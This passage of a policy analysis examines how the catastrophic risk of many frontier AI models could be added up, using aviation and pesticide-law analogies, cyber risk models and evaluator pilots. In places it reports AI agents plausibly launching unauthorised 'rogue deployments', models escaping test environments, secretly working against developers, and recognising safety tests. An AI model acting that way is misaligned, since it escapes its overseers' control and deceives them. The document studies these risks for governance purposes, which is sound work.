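### Later models may make the world safer

A new model can reduce the risk from existing ones, which simple addition doesn't account for. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders fix them as well as helping attackers use them. Suppose existing models carry a combined risk of 1% a year, and a new model adds 0.1% of its own but helps defenders reduce the existing risk to 0.7%. The total falls to about 0.8%, whereas simple addition would give 1.1%.

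Any sensible estimate of the total should allow for this. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between AI's offensive and defensive uses as uncertain, and efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature, but there is little concrete evidence that most of the others work against AI-related harm.

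The benefits may also arrive later than the dangers. An attacker can use a software flaw as soon as a model finds it, whereas a defender has to write a fix and get people to install it. A limited release that gives defenders early access may reduce this delay, but it is less useful if an open-weight model with the same abilities is already available.

A bigger difficulty is that this defence requires someone to estimate the overall risk. To show that a new model lowers that risk, a developer has to compare it with and without the model. A developer that has never made such an estimate has no basis for claiming that its next model will make the world safer.

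### No developer can answer for its rivals

Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's view that its framework will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. Both companies are right, because a developer usually can't inspect a rival's model in any depth and can't force the rival to withdraw it.

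But, as with Anthropic's argument against acting alone, this does not justify leaving out a company's own earlier models.

Companies have also been willing to judge their rivals' models when this worked in their favour, as in OpenAI's and Meta's clauses. A company that knows enough about its competitors' models to lower its own safeguards should also know enough to estimate roughly how much those models add to the total risk.

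The people who write laws and codes also cannot rely on this argument, because their rules can cover many developers at once. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared method of measurement for all companies. This would reduce the pressure to match the least careful company and make results much easier to compare. But the threshold would still apply to one model at a time, so the total risk could grow with the number of models.

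### A strict enough limit on each model

Perhaps nobody needs to track the total if the limit on each model is low enough. Aviation works roughly like this. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains the origin of the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The British Civil Aviation Authority worked it out for Concorde, in a process that began in the 1960s:

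1. The authority put the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight hour.
2. It roughly estimated that problems with the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents. All catastrophic system failures together should therefore happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours.
3. Checking that every hazard together stayed within this total proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share.

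In numbers:

(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to each possible failure, so an aircraft with 100 of them could reach one in 10 million and still comply. Likewise, the figure that Campos and colleagues give, one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years, is the allowance for a single possible failure. The allowance for all 100 together would be one event per 1,142 plane-years.

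The authority started with a total risk and divided it into limits that engineers could apply to one failure at a time. The same method would suit AI quite well, because a developer could keep to its limit without knowing about its rivals' models. But somebody would first have to choose the total risk and the number of models.

None of the AI instruments states how many models its limit assumes, and most have no numerical limit on risk. Anthropic comes closest, because it defines absolute risk as the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own, but it does not state how many developers or models it assumes.

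Suppose a government accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe over five years from all frontier models and expected 45 releases, as in the first worked example. If the risks were independent, each model could carry a risk of at most about 0.022%, or roughly 1 in 4,500. The 0.1% that developers accepted in that example is more than four times that limit. If companies released 90 models instead, the total risk would reach about 2% even if every model met the 0.022% limit.

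An aircraft's designers can at least list its possible failures before it flies. The number of frontier models is harder to know in advance because it depends on how many companies enter the market, how often they release models and what counts as a new model. A risk limit based on an expected number of models would need revising whenever that number was wrong.

Aviation regulators also don't rely on the one-in-a-billion figure alone. Under the FAA guidance, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience indicates that such a failure can happen. Engineers must also check whether failures they treated as independent could have a common cause, such as a design or maintenance error. If two independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, both should fail at once 0.01% of the time, but a flaw that disables both could raise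 this to 1%.

The FAA does not treat the figures as targets for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft in service have remained acceptably safe under the figures and the other rules together. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of firm guarantees and probability estimates in all five industries they compared, including nuclear power and finance. They argue that current AI models are too opaque for such strong guarantees.

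An AI limit would therefore have much less to back it up if its assumptions were wrong. Stating the assumptions would at least let others check them. If a framework said that its limit assumed nine frontier releases a year across the industry, anyone could tell that the assumption was wrong once a tenth came out that year.

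## What would have to be measured to add risk up

To check the total risk against a limit, developers would first have to agree on which harm they are counting and over what period. They would then have to estimate the absolute risk, compare it with a fixed baseline, work out how much of each new model's use is additional and how much replaces use of older models, and judge how far the models' failures depend on one another. Developers could settle the harm and the period fairly quickly because these are matters of definition, but the other steps require evidence.

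### One harm and one period

Developers and legislators define catastrophe in different ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI's framework at the time defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and California's at more than 50. An attack that killed 60 people and injured nobody else would meet California's definition but neither company's. If xAI and OpenAI each reported a 0.1% risk, adding the figures would combine the chances of harms of different sizes.

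One solution is for each developer to estimate the chance of exceeding several levels of damage, such as $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Each developer could keep its own definition for its own decisions, and anyone calculating a total could use a level for which all of them had made estimates. Deaths would need a separate scale.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Campos and colleagues, recommends stating risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. If the severity is hard to quantify, it recommends describing the harm in words and limiting only its probability, for example to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

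A yearly figure is useful because anyone can extend it to a longer period:

risk over several years = 1 − ∏(1 − h_t)

Here h_t is the chance of a catastrophe in year t, given that none has happened earlier, and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the years together. Each term is the chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe. If h_t is 10% every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

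The formula doesn't assume that the years are independent, because each h_t already takes the earlier safe years into account. It also allows the risk to change. Suppose the risk from all frontier models is 0.2% in the first year and doubles every year after that. The five-year risk is then

1 − (0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 × 0.968) ≈ 0.061, or about 6.1%

Someone who expected the first year's risk to continue unchanged would have calculated about 1%.

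A limit must also state what it covers. In the earlier example, three developers made 45 releases over five years, each with a 0.1% risk. But a limit of 0.1% could mean at least four things:

| What may carry a 0.1% risk | Number in five years | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One release, for each year it stays in use | 135 | 12.6% |
| One release, over its whole time in use | 45 | 4.4% |
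| One developer, for one year | 15 | 1.5% |
| The whole industry, for one year | 5 | 0.5% |

The first row assumes that every model is in use from the start of its release year to the end of the fifth year. The limit is 0.1% in every row, but the highest total is about 25 times the lowest. The example from Campos and colleagues has the same ambiguity. The yearly risk is at most 10% if the 10% covers all language models together, but it could reach 65% if the 10% applies separately to each of ten models.

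### Absolute risk and a fixed baseline

Developers can't estimate absolute risk from test scores alone. Touzet and colleagues describe the scores as inputs to a risk model, which also has to account for who might cause the harm, whom they would target and how the harm would happen.

Once developers have an estimate of absolute risk, they can compare it with a fixed baseline to see how far risk has risen. Suppose the chance of a crippling attack on a power grid was 2% a year in 2023. Three companies then release models, and the chance rises to 2.5%, then 2.8%, then 3.2%. Measured against the 2023 baseline, AI has added 1.2 percentage points.

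Working out each company's contribution is harder. If each company compared the risk with its own model to the risk in 2023, ignoring the other two models, the three might report increases of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points. The total of 1.8 points would be too high because an attacker who already has one model gains less from another. If each company instead compared the risk just before and just after its release, the increases would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 points, which add up to the correct 1.2.

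A moving baseline doesn't hide the total risk if someone records every increase in percentage points and adds them up. The sum would still miss changes in risk between releases, such as criminals finding a new use for an old model. Developers would therefore also need to re-estimate the absolute risk from time to time and compare it with the fixed baseline.

The fixed baseline is also becoming harder to measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and related fields. In it, Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers use AI in ways that are hard to detect. Researchers might then have to recruit volunteers and compare their performance with and without AI. This is a good reason to collect and preserve data from the early 2020s now.

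### What each model adds or replaces

For AI accidents, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight hours might be the number of tasks a model carries out or the time it spends working without supervision.

Suppose an old model performs 10 billion tasks a year, with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catastrophe per task. Its yearly risk is about 0.1%. The developer then releases a model that is twice as safe per task. The new model takes over 8 billion of the old model's tasks and attracts another 22 billion:

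| | Tasks a year | Risk per task | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model before the release | 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.10% |
| Old model after the release | 2 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.02% |
| New model | 30 billion | 1 in 20 trillion | 0.15% |
| Both models after the release | 32 billion | | 0.17% |

The new model is safer than the old one, but the total risk has risen by 70% because people use AI much more. A per-model assessment could correctly show an improvement and miss the increase in total risk.

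The risk from deliberate misuse depends mainly on how many people would attack, how often they would try, and which other models they could use. A million more students using a chatbot for homework would hardly affect the risk of bioterrorism, but one more terrorist group might.

Developers can count the tasks run on their own systems, including internal use, but nobody can reliably count those run on open-weight models, because people run their own copies. An estimate would have to rely on download counts, surveys or data from companies that rent out computing power, and it would need a wide margin of error.

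### How far models fail together

The 45 releases carried a total risk of 4.4% if their risks were independent and 0.1% if all the risk came from one shared cause. Now suppose that half of each release's 0.1% comes from a flaw common to all the models and the other half is independent. The shared half counts once and the independent half counts 45 times:

1 − 0.9995 × 0.9995^45 ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3%

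For small risks, the total is roughly the shared part plus 45 times the independent part, so even a small independent part matters a great deal. If 90% of each release's risk were shared, the total would still be about 0.54%, more than five times the risk of a single release. The number of shared causes matters less. If half the risk were shared only among each developer's own models, giving three shared causes instead of one, the total would be about 2.4%.

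A shared cause lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, but not the expected number of catastrophes. With 45 releases at 0.1% each, the expected number is 0.045 however the risks are correlated. If the risks are independent, that comes mostly from a 4.4% chance of a single catastrophe. If they have one shared cause, it comes from a 0.1% chance that all 45 models fail. A full account would report both the chance of at least one catastrophe and the expected number, since someone who saw only the drop from 4.4% to 0.1% might think that relying on a single safeguard had made the world safer.

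Measuring dependence is difficult even within one risk model. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. They found that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. But estimating every correlation adds more uncertain numbers, so it may not improve the risk estimate.

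With 45 releases, there would be 990 pairs of models, each with a correlation to estimate. Listing the causes of failure that models share would be much easier. If 15 models rely on the same filter, a developer needs one estimate of the chance that the filter fails and a list of the models it protects, instead of 105 separate correlations. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the list of shared causes should include filters, monitoring systems and training environments. It would miss flaws that nobody has thought of, so it would probably understate how much the models have in common.

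### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose all 45 releases have now been retired without a catastrophe. If the releases were independent and each carried the same risk p of causing one, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)^45, which falls to 5% when p is about 6.4%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only risks above about 6.4% per release, which is 64 times the 0.1% limit.

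Developers would need about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk of catastrophe per release is no more than 0.1%. At nine releases a year, this would take more than 330 years.

Real records provide even weaker evidence. If the models share a cause of risk, 45 safe outcomes may be closer to one independent test than to 45. Later models are also more capable than earlier ones, and a model released last month has had little time to cause harm.

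A clean record is still some evidence about risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. But the bound applies to the models available in those years, and it may be of little use for estimating the risk from a new model that can help an attacker much more.

Near misses could provide evidence sooner, because models escape from test environments more often than they cause catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues found that such events were poorly documented. Even with good records, someone would have to estimate how likely an escape is to end in catastrophe.

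### Nine models of cyberattacks

Researchers have made more progress quantifying AI risk in cybersecurity than in any other domain. The hard part of the approach Campos and colleagues proposed is building the risk model that connects a capability threshold to a risk threshold.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models. Each covers one kind of attack, ranging from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a leading state that spies on defence contractors or government agencies. The models combine four quantities:

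expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The baseline is again a world with little or no help from AI. One model covers ransomware gangs that attack small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations and assumed that about 200 had the right size and skills. They estimated that 40% of these groups targeted companies of this size, 40% of those both encrypted and stole data, and 29% of those broke in through software flaws. This left about ten gangs, each making an estimated 200 or so attempts a year.

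They then linked the quantities to scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which uses real software flaws. For each of several tasks of increasing difficulty, experts imagined an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. They estimated how many gangs would attack with its help, how often the attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their answers at a workshop and then estimated again.

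This was slow work. The ransomware model alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each round, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different kinds of security expert, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total loss.

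The AI systems of 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models. The increase was largest for invoice fraud by amateurs, partly because AI helps criminals write personalised emails. The expected loss rose much further with a hypothetical system that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase across the models, so AI seems to contribute to both the number and quality of attacks.

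The estimated loss fell for two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the method may also have contributed. Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the extreme losses that had raised the baseline average.

The risk models are useful for measuring cumulative risk because they estimate what happens when attackers have access to an AI system of a given ability, whichever company made it. They therefore give a total across developers for each type of attack, without adding up the risk from each release. A researcher could estimate how much risk a new AI model adds by running the calculation with and without it.

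But the risk models assume that attackers can fully use the AI system's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which would depend on how many AI models the attacker could try. If a particular attacker had an independent 20% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of five equally useful models, the chance of getting past at least one would be 67%.

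Expected losses are easier to add than probabilities of catastrophe, because their sum is correct even when the losses are correlated. But the nine results don't add up to the world's total cyber risk, because they cover only some kinds of attack and Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario to make it accurate. Adding them could also count some damage twice. For example, the model of criminals who steal and sell passwords includes the losses from ransomware attacks that use those passwords.

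An average can also hide the possibility of rare, extreme losses, the danger that matters most here. An expected loss of $500 million a year could mean steady losses of that size or a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $500 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extreme losses poorly, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a certain amount.

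### How far to trust the estimates

The inputs are very uncertain, even before anyone estimates the effect of AI. In the baseline, the plausible number of ransomware gangs ranged from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts per gang from 75 to 500. The central estimate was 2,000 attempts a year, but the total would be 75 if both figures were at the low end and 20,000 if both were at the high end.

The human experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should usually give a wider range, but only some did so consistently. One expert estimated AI-assisted attacks at a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

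Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total ransomware risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues think the models that rely on Claude may therefore underestimate the risk, and they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

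Some evidence suggests that expert review catches mistakes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities with the reasons for them, after falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. The expert objected to all three. But this was one person checking estimates in the field with the most data, so it doesn't show that experts could spot errors in a model of AI takeover.

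*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends expert estimates by noting that the US nuclear regulator successfully uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The paper expects tests and experiments to replace some expert judgement about AI risk over time.

Jackson and colleagues are more cautious, although their team includes Murray and other researchers who worked on the cyber models. They see expert judgement partly as a way to make up for tests that measure the wrong things, and warn that relying on it too much moves the uncertainty into people's opinions. Nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but this is harder for AI systems, which do many kinds of work in open-ended settings. Using one AI system to estimate the danger of others is also somewhat circular, especially if future systems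 recognise when they are taking part in a safety assessment.

The most serious criticism is that nobody can check the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models are meant to predict have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as testing how much the result changes when one input changes, but a model can pass these checks and still be wrong.

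They also warn that many current methods give only a lower bound, because they cover a small part of the possible harm. A limit on total risk needs an upper bound. The cyber models also overstate risk in some ways, because they assume that safeguards fail and leave out new defences, so it is unclear whether their estimates are too high or too low overall.

Numerical predictions still have an advantage because they are much easier to disprove than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase losses from cybercrime. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase and losses barely change, researchers know they need to revise the model. Jackson and colleagues also recommend using several risk models with different assumptions. If the results differ, researchers can see which assumptions matter most.

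### What ordered ratings could track

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes one way to give ratings numerical ranges, a ten-level scale from Wisakanto and colleagues that combines severity of harm with broad bands of likelihood.

Even ratings with no numbers behind them could show some changes in total risk. Suppose several developers rate all the models they have in use on the same scale:

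| Rating | Models in January | Models in December |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | 8 |
| Low | 12 | 9 |

Every January model can be paired with a December model with the same or a higher rating, and four December models are left over. This is strong evidence that the total has risen, if the developers apply the scale consistently and the amount of use and the shared causes haven't changed much. It doesn't show whether the total has doubled or risen tenfold.

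In other cases, the ratings would not even show whether total risk had risen or fallen. If there were one moderate-risk model and 20 low-risk models in December, there would be fewer moderate-risk models than in January but more low-risk ones. Whether the total had risen would depend on how many low-risk models are as dangerous as one moderate-risk model, which an ordered scale doesn't specify.

Ratings could also help developers choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may disagree widely about yearly damage but agree on which measures would reduce it most. Developers may therefore need only a ranking of the safeguards to choose between them.

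The main weakness is that the meaning of a rating can change. As developers get used to more capable models, they may start to rate as "low" a risk they would have rated "moderate" two years earlier. They could check for this by re-rating the same few older models alongside each new one. If an old model's rating fell while its use and safeguards stayed the same, the developer would have either learned something new about the model or relaxed its standard. Comparing each new model's risk directly with that of one of these older models would also reveal some increases too small to change the rating.

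## Who could keep the total, and with what powers

Even if every developer rated its models consistently, someone would still have to collect the ratings and add them up, and no organisation has this job. METR, the non-profit that reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, has come closest. In its pilot, four rival companies shared confidential information for a single public report.

### Four functions

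Whoever keeps the total would first need comparable reports from every developer, covering the same harm and period and using the same fixed baseline. Leaving out one developer can make the total far too low. If three developers each pose a 0.1% yearly risk and a fourth poses 1%, the total is about 1.3% if the risks are independent. If the fourth declines to report, the total appears to be about 0.3%.

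The keeper would then pool the reports. If two developers isolate their models with the same commercial software, each knows that its own models depend on it, but only someone who reads both reports can see that one flaw would expose both companies. The keeper would hold the reports in confidence because neither developer is likely to tell a rival or the public exactly how its defences work.

Next, the keeper would publish its estimate as a range, such as a yearly risk of 0.3% to 3%, and explain why the range is so wide. It would also need to recalculate earlier estimates whenever it changed its method, so that readers don't mistake a change in method for a change in risk.

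Finally, the keeper needs a rule for what to do when the estimate rises. Developers should know the rule in advance, because any of them may want to dispute a rise that could delay its next model. The keeper could first demand an explanation, then require extra safeguards from every developer, and block releases only as a last resort. A fixed limit of 1% would be hard to apply if the estimate ranged from 0.3% to 3%. It might be easier to act on a change, such as both ends of the range doubling within a year.

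### METR's pilot

In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR said it aimed to assess whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. It planned to assess each company as a whole and combine the results.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a first attempt. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies on which confidential facts it could disclose, and published one report on all four. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them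 very hard to stop.

METR pooled confidential evidence and published a joint conclusion, although it covered only one kind of danger and stated the conclusion in words rather than numbers. It also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. No rule required anyone to respond to this public warning of rising risk across four developers.

The pilot also shows how much a voluntary keeper depends on the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions, including which redactions it challenged. It also says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

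### What the candidates can see and do

| Candidate | Evidence it can get | Who has to cooperate | What it could do about a rising total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Model Reports, other documents, its own tests | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Demand safeguards, though the law sets no limit on the total |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summaries on internal use, incident reports | Large developers; smaller ones for incidents | Warn other officials |
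| Auditors under Illinois law | Nearly everything relevant to one developer's compliance, from 2028 | Large developers | Report breaches of a developer's own rules |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models and information that developers choose to share | Nobody | Publish findings and advise ministers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same, plus open-weight models | Nobody | Publish findings and advise other agencies |
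| Frontier Model Forum | What its members agree to share | Nobody outside its membership | Recommend a response to members |

The AI Office is best placed to keep the total, because it can compel several competitors to provide information and can act on what it learns. Its powers also reach companies that have not signed the Code. It knows less about models that developers use only internally, and California's summaries could help fill that gap. Combining the two sources would require a confidentiality agreement. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have such an agreement, but it is unclear whether a US state's emergency office would qualify.

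An auditing firm with several AI clients might notice a flaw they all share. But it would normally owe each client confidentiality, and Illinois does not require auditors to compare developers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government's science and technology department, has more relevant experience. It has tested models from several companies before release, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models. That report mostly covered what the models could do, so estimating catastrophic risk from it would take much more work. The institute has no power to make a developer hand over a model.

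The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, also tests companies' models by agreement. It can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, as it did with several from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Both institutes can consult intelligence agencies about likely attackers, a part of the estimate that companies know little about. The US government may also see more models through a voluntary scheme for pre-release examination, which the president ordered in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

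The Frontier Model Forum could probably write a common reporting form faster than any government. Its members have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But its members also fund and govern it, so it would be publishing an estimate of how dangerous they are, and it can't require non-members to report.

A workable arrangement might therefore leave the AI Office in charge and give much of the calculation to specialists. METR already provides technical assistance to the office and works with the UK institute. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free access to their models.

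### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three.

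The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the main ones. By 31 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then.

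The accord could produce six sets of audits that nobody can combine. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could choose a common format for reporting risk. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

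On 12 September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they hide. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

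OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work differs considerably, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
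- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

This falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could see the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot but say clearly that it does not meet the pledge.

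Some of the terms are useful, however. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes a four-month project by a team of six. It says that its right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the agreement. Whoever keeps the total would need the same right, because readers can't interpret an estimate without knowing what evidence is missing.

METR now has people or projects inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to spot weaknesses the two companies share. But neither pledge requires an evaluator to estimate the companies' combined risk, and the differences in access would make the results hard to compare.

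Embedded evaluators could also help decide whether a developer has met the conditions for a response. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models covered in August was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a rising total is meant to trigger extra safeguards, the developers that would have to implement them should not be the only judges of whether the total has risen.

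### How pesticide law adds up risk

Since 1996, US law has required regulators to consider several pesticides together. In 1993, a National Research Council committee added up young children's exposure to five organophosphates, insecticides that block the same enzyme in the nervous system. It estimated that some two-year-olds were taking in more than the official daily limit when all five were counted towards it.

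Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a limit on one pesticide's residue in food, it must consider available information about other substances with "a common mechanism of toxicity". It must also find a reasonable certainty that the residue will cause no harm. The law therefore requires the EPA to add up risks and sets a criterion for accepting them.

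To add up the organophosphates, the EPA converted each into an equivalent amount of one of them, methamidophos. As a simplified, invented example, suppose 250 units of pesticide A reduce the enzyme's activity in rats by 10%, and the EPA wants people's exposure to be at least 100 times lower. The limit is then 2.5 units. Pesticide B is a tenth as potent, so its limit is 25 units. A child who takes in 2 units of A and 10 units of B is within both limits, but the combined exposure is

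2 + (10 × 0.1) = 3 units of A

This exceeds 2.5, so the combination fails even though each pesticide passes.

The EPA did this for about 30 organophosphates. It had toxicity studies in rats, years of government measurements of residues in food, and surveys of what people ate, and it added estimates of exposure from drinking water and household use. It identified the organophosphates as a group in 1999, published a preliminary assessment in 2001 and a revised one in 2002, and finished in 2006, ten years after the law passed.

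By then the EPA had secured an end to nearly all household use of two common organophosphates, chlorpyrifos and diazinon, and to the use of a third, methyl parathion, on many fruits and vegetables. It acted mainly on assessments of each pesticide individually. The combined assessment in 2006 found that the remaining uses together met the safety standard, so it mostly confirmed that the earlier restrictions were enough. The prospect of a combined assessment may still have encouraged manufacturers to give up some uses.

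The law's basic design would suit AI. The EPA still decides on one product at a time, but it has to consider related products each time. It adds up the risks only of pesticides that act the same way, so it does not need a common unit for every kind of harm. An AI regulator could similarly start by adding up the risks of all the models that can help with one type of cyberattack.

The comparison fails in several other ways. The EPA could measure doses in rats and residues on apples, whereas nobody can run a controlled experiment on catastrophes. A pesticide's toxicity also stays the same, while a model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new software. And if an AI assessment took ten years, companies would release 90 models before it was finished, at a rate of nine a year.

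The EPA adds together the risks of pesticides that block the same enzyme because they do more damage in combination. A flaw shared by two AI models instead makes their risks overlap, so an AI regulator should group models by the harm they could cause and use their shared flaws to work out the overlap.

The EPA also has more power. Companies generally can't sell a pesticide in the United States until the EPA has registered it. No frontier AI developer needs comparable approval under the EU Code or the state laws.

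### The smallest changes in wording

A company framework, the EU Code and a state law could all count cumulative risk with a few extra sentences. Possible wording, in plain language rather than legal drafting:

| Instrument | Text to add |
|---|---|
| Company framework | Twice a year, we will publish a range for the yearly chance that any of our models still in use causes a catastrophe. If both ends of the range have doubled within a year, our board must approve the next release and publish its reasons. |
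| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | "Overall systemic risk" means the combined risk from this model and all the signatory's other models in use. Signatories will estimate it in the form the AI Office specifies. |
| California's SB 53 | Every year, each large developer will report the combined catastrophic risk from all its frontier models, in the form the Office of Emergency Services specifies. The office will publish a range for all these developers together. If both ends double within a year, it will recommend a response to the legislature. |

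The company version sets no limit on the total. A board could approve a release despite a rising total, but it would have to explain its decision. A careful developer would therefore not have to stop while its rivals continued.

The EU change is the shortest but would have the strongest effect, because it would extend the Code's existing bar on release to cover the total risk from all of a signatory's models. A company could comply by withdrawing an old model instead of delaying a new one. The Code can't require the AI Office to add up different signatories' estimates, but the office could do this on its own initiative.

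California's version would give the state information and a deadline for political debate. It would not change the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires that the harm come from a single incident. To count the 40 cyberattacks in the earlier example, legislators would need to add "or a series of incidents with a common cause within 12 months" to the definition. New York and Illinois could make the same changes, since they borrowed California's definition.

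### What it would cost

Confidentiality would make the total hard to check. After an 11-week investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is a good model for publishing an uncertain estimate, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the risk.

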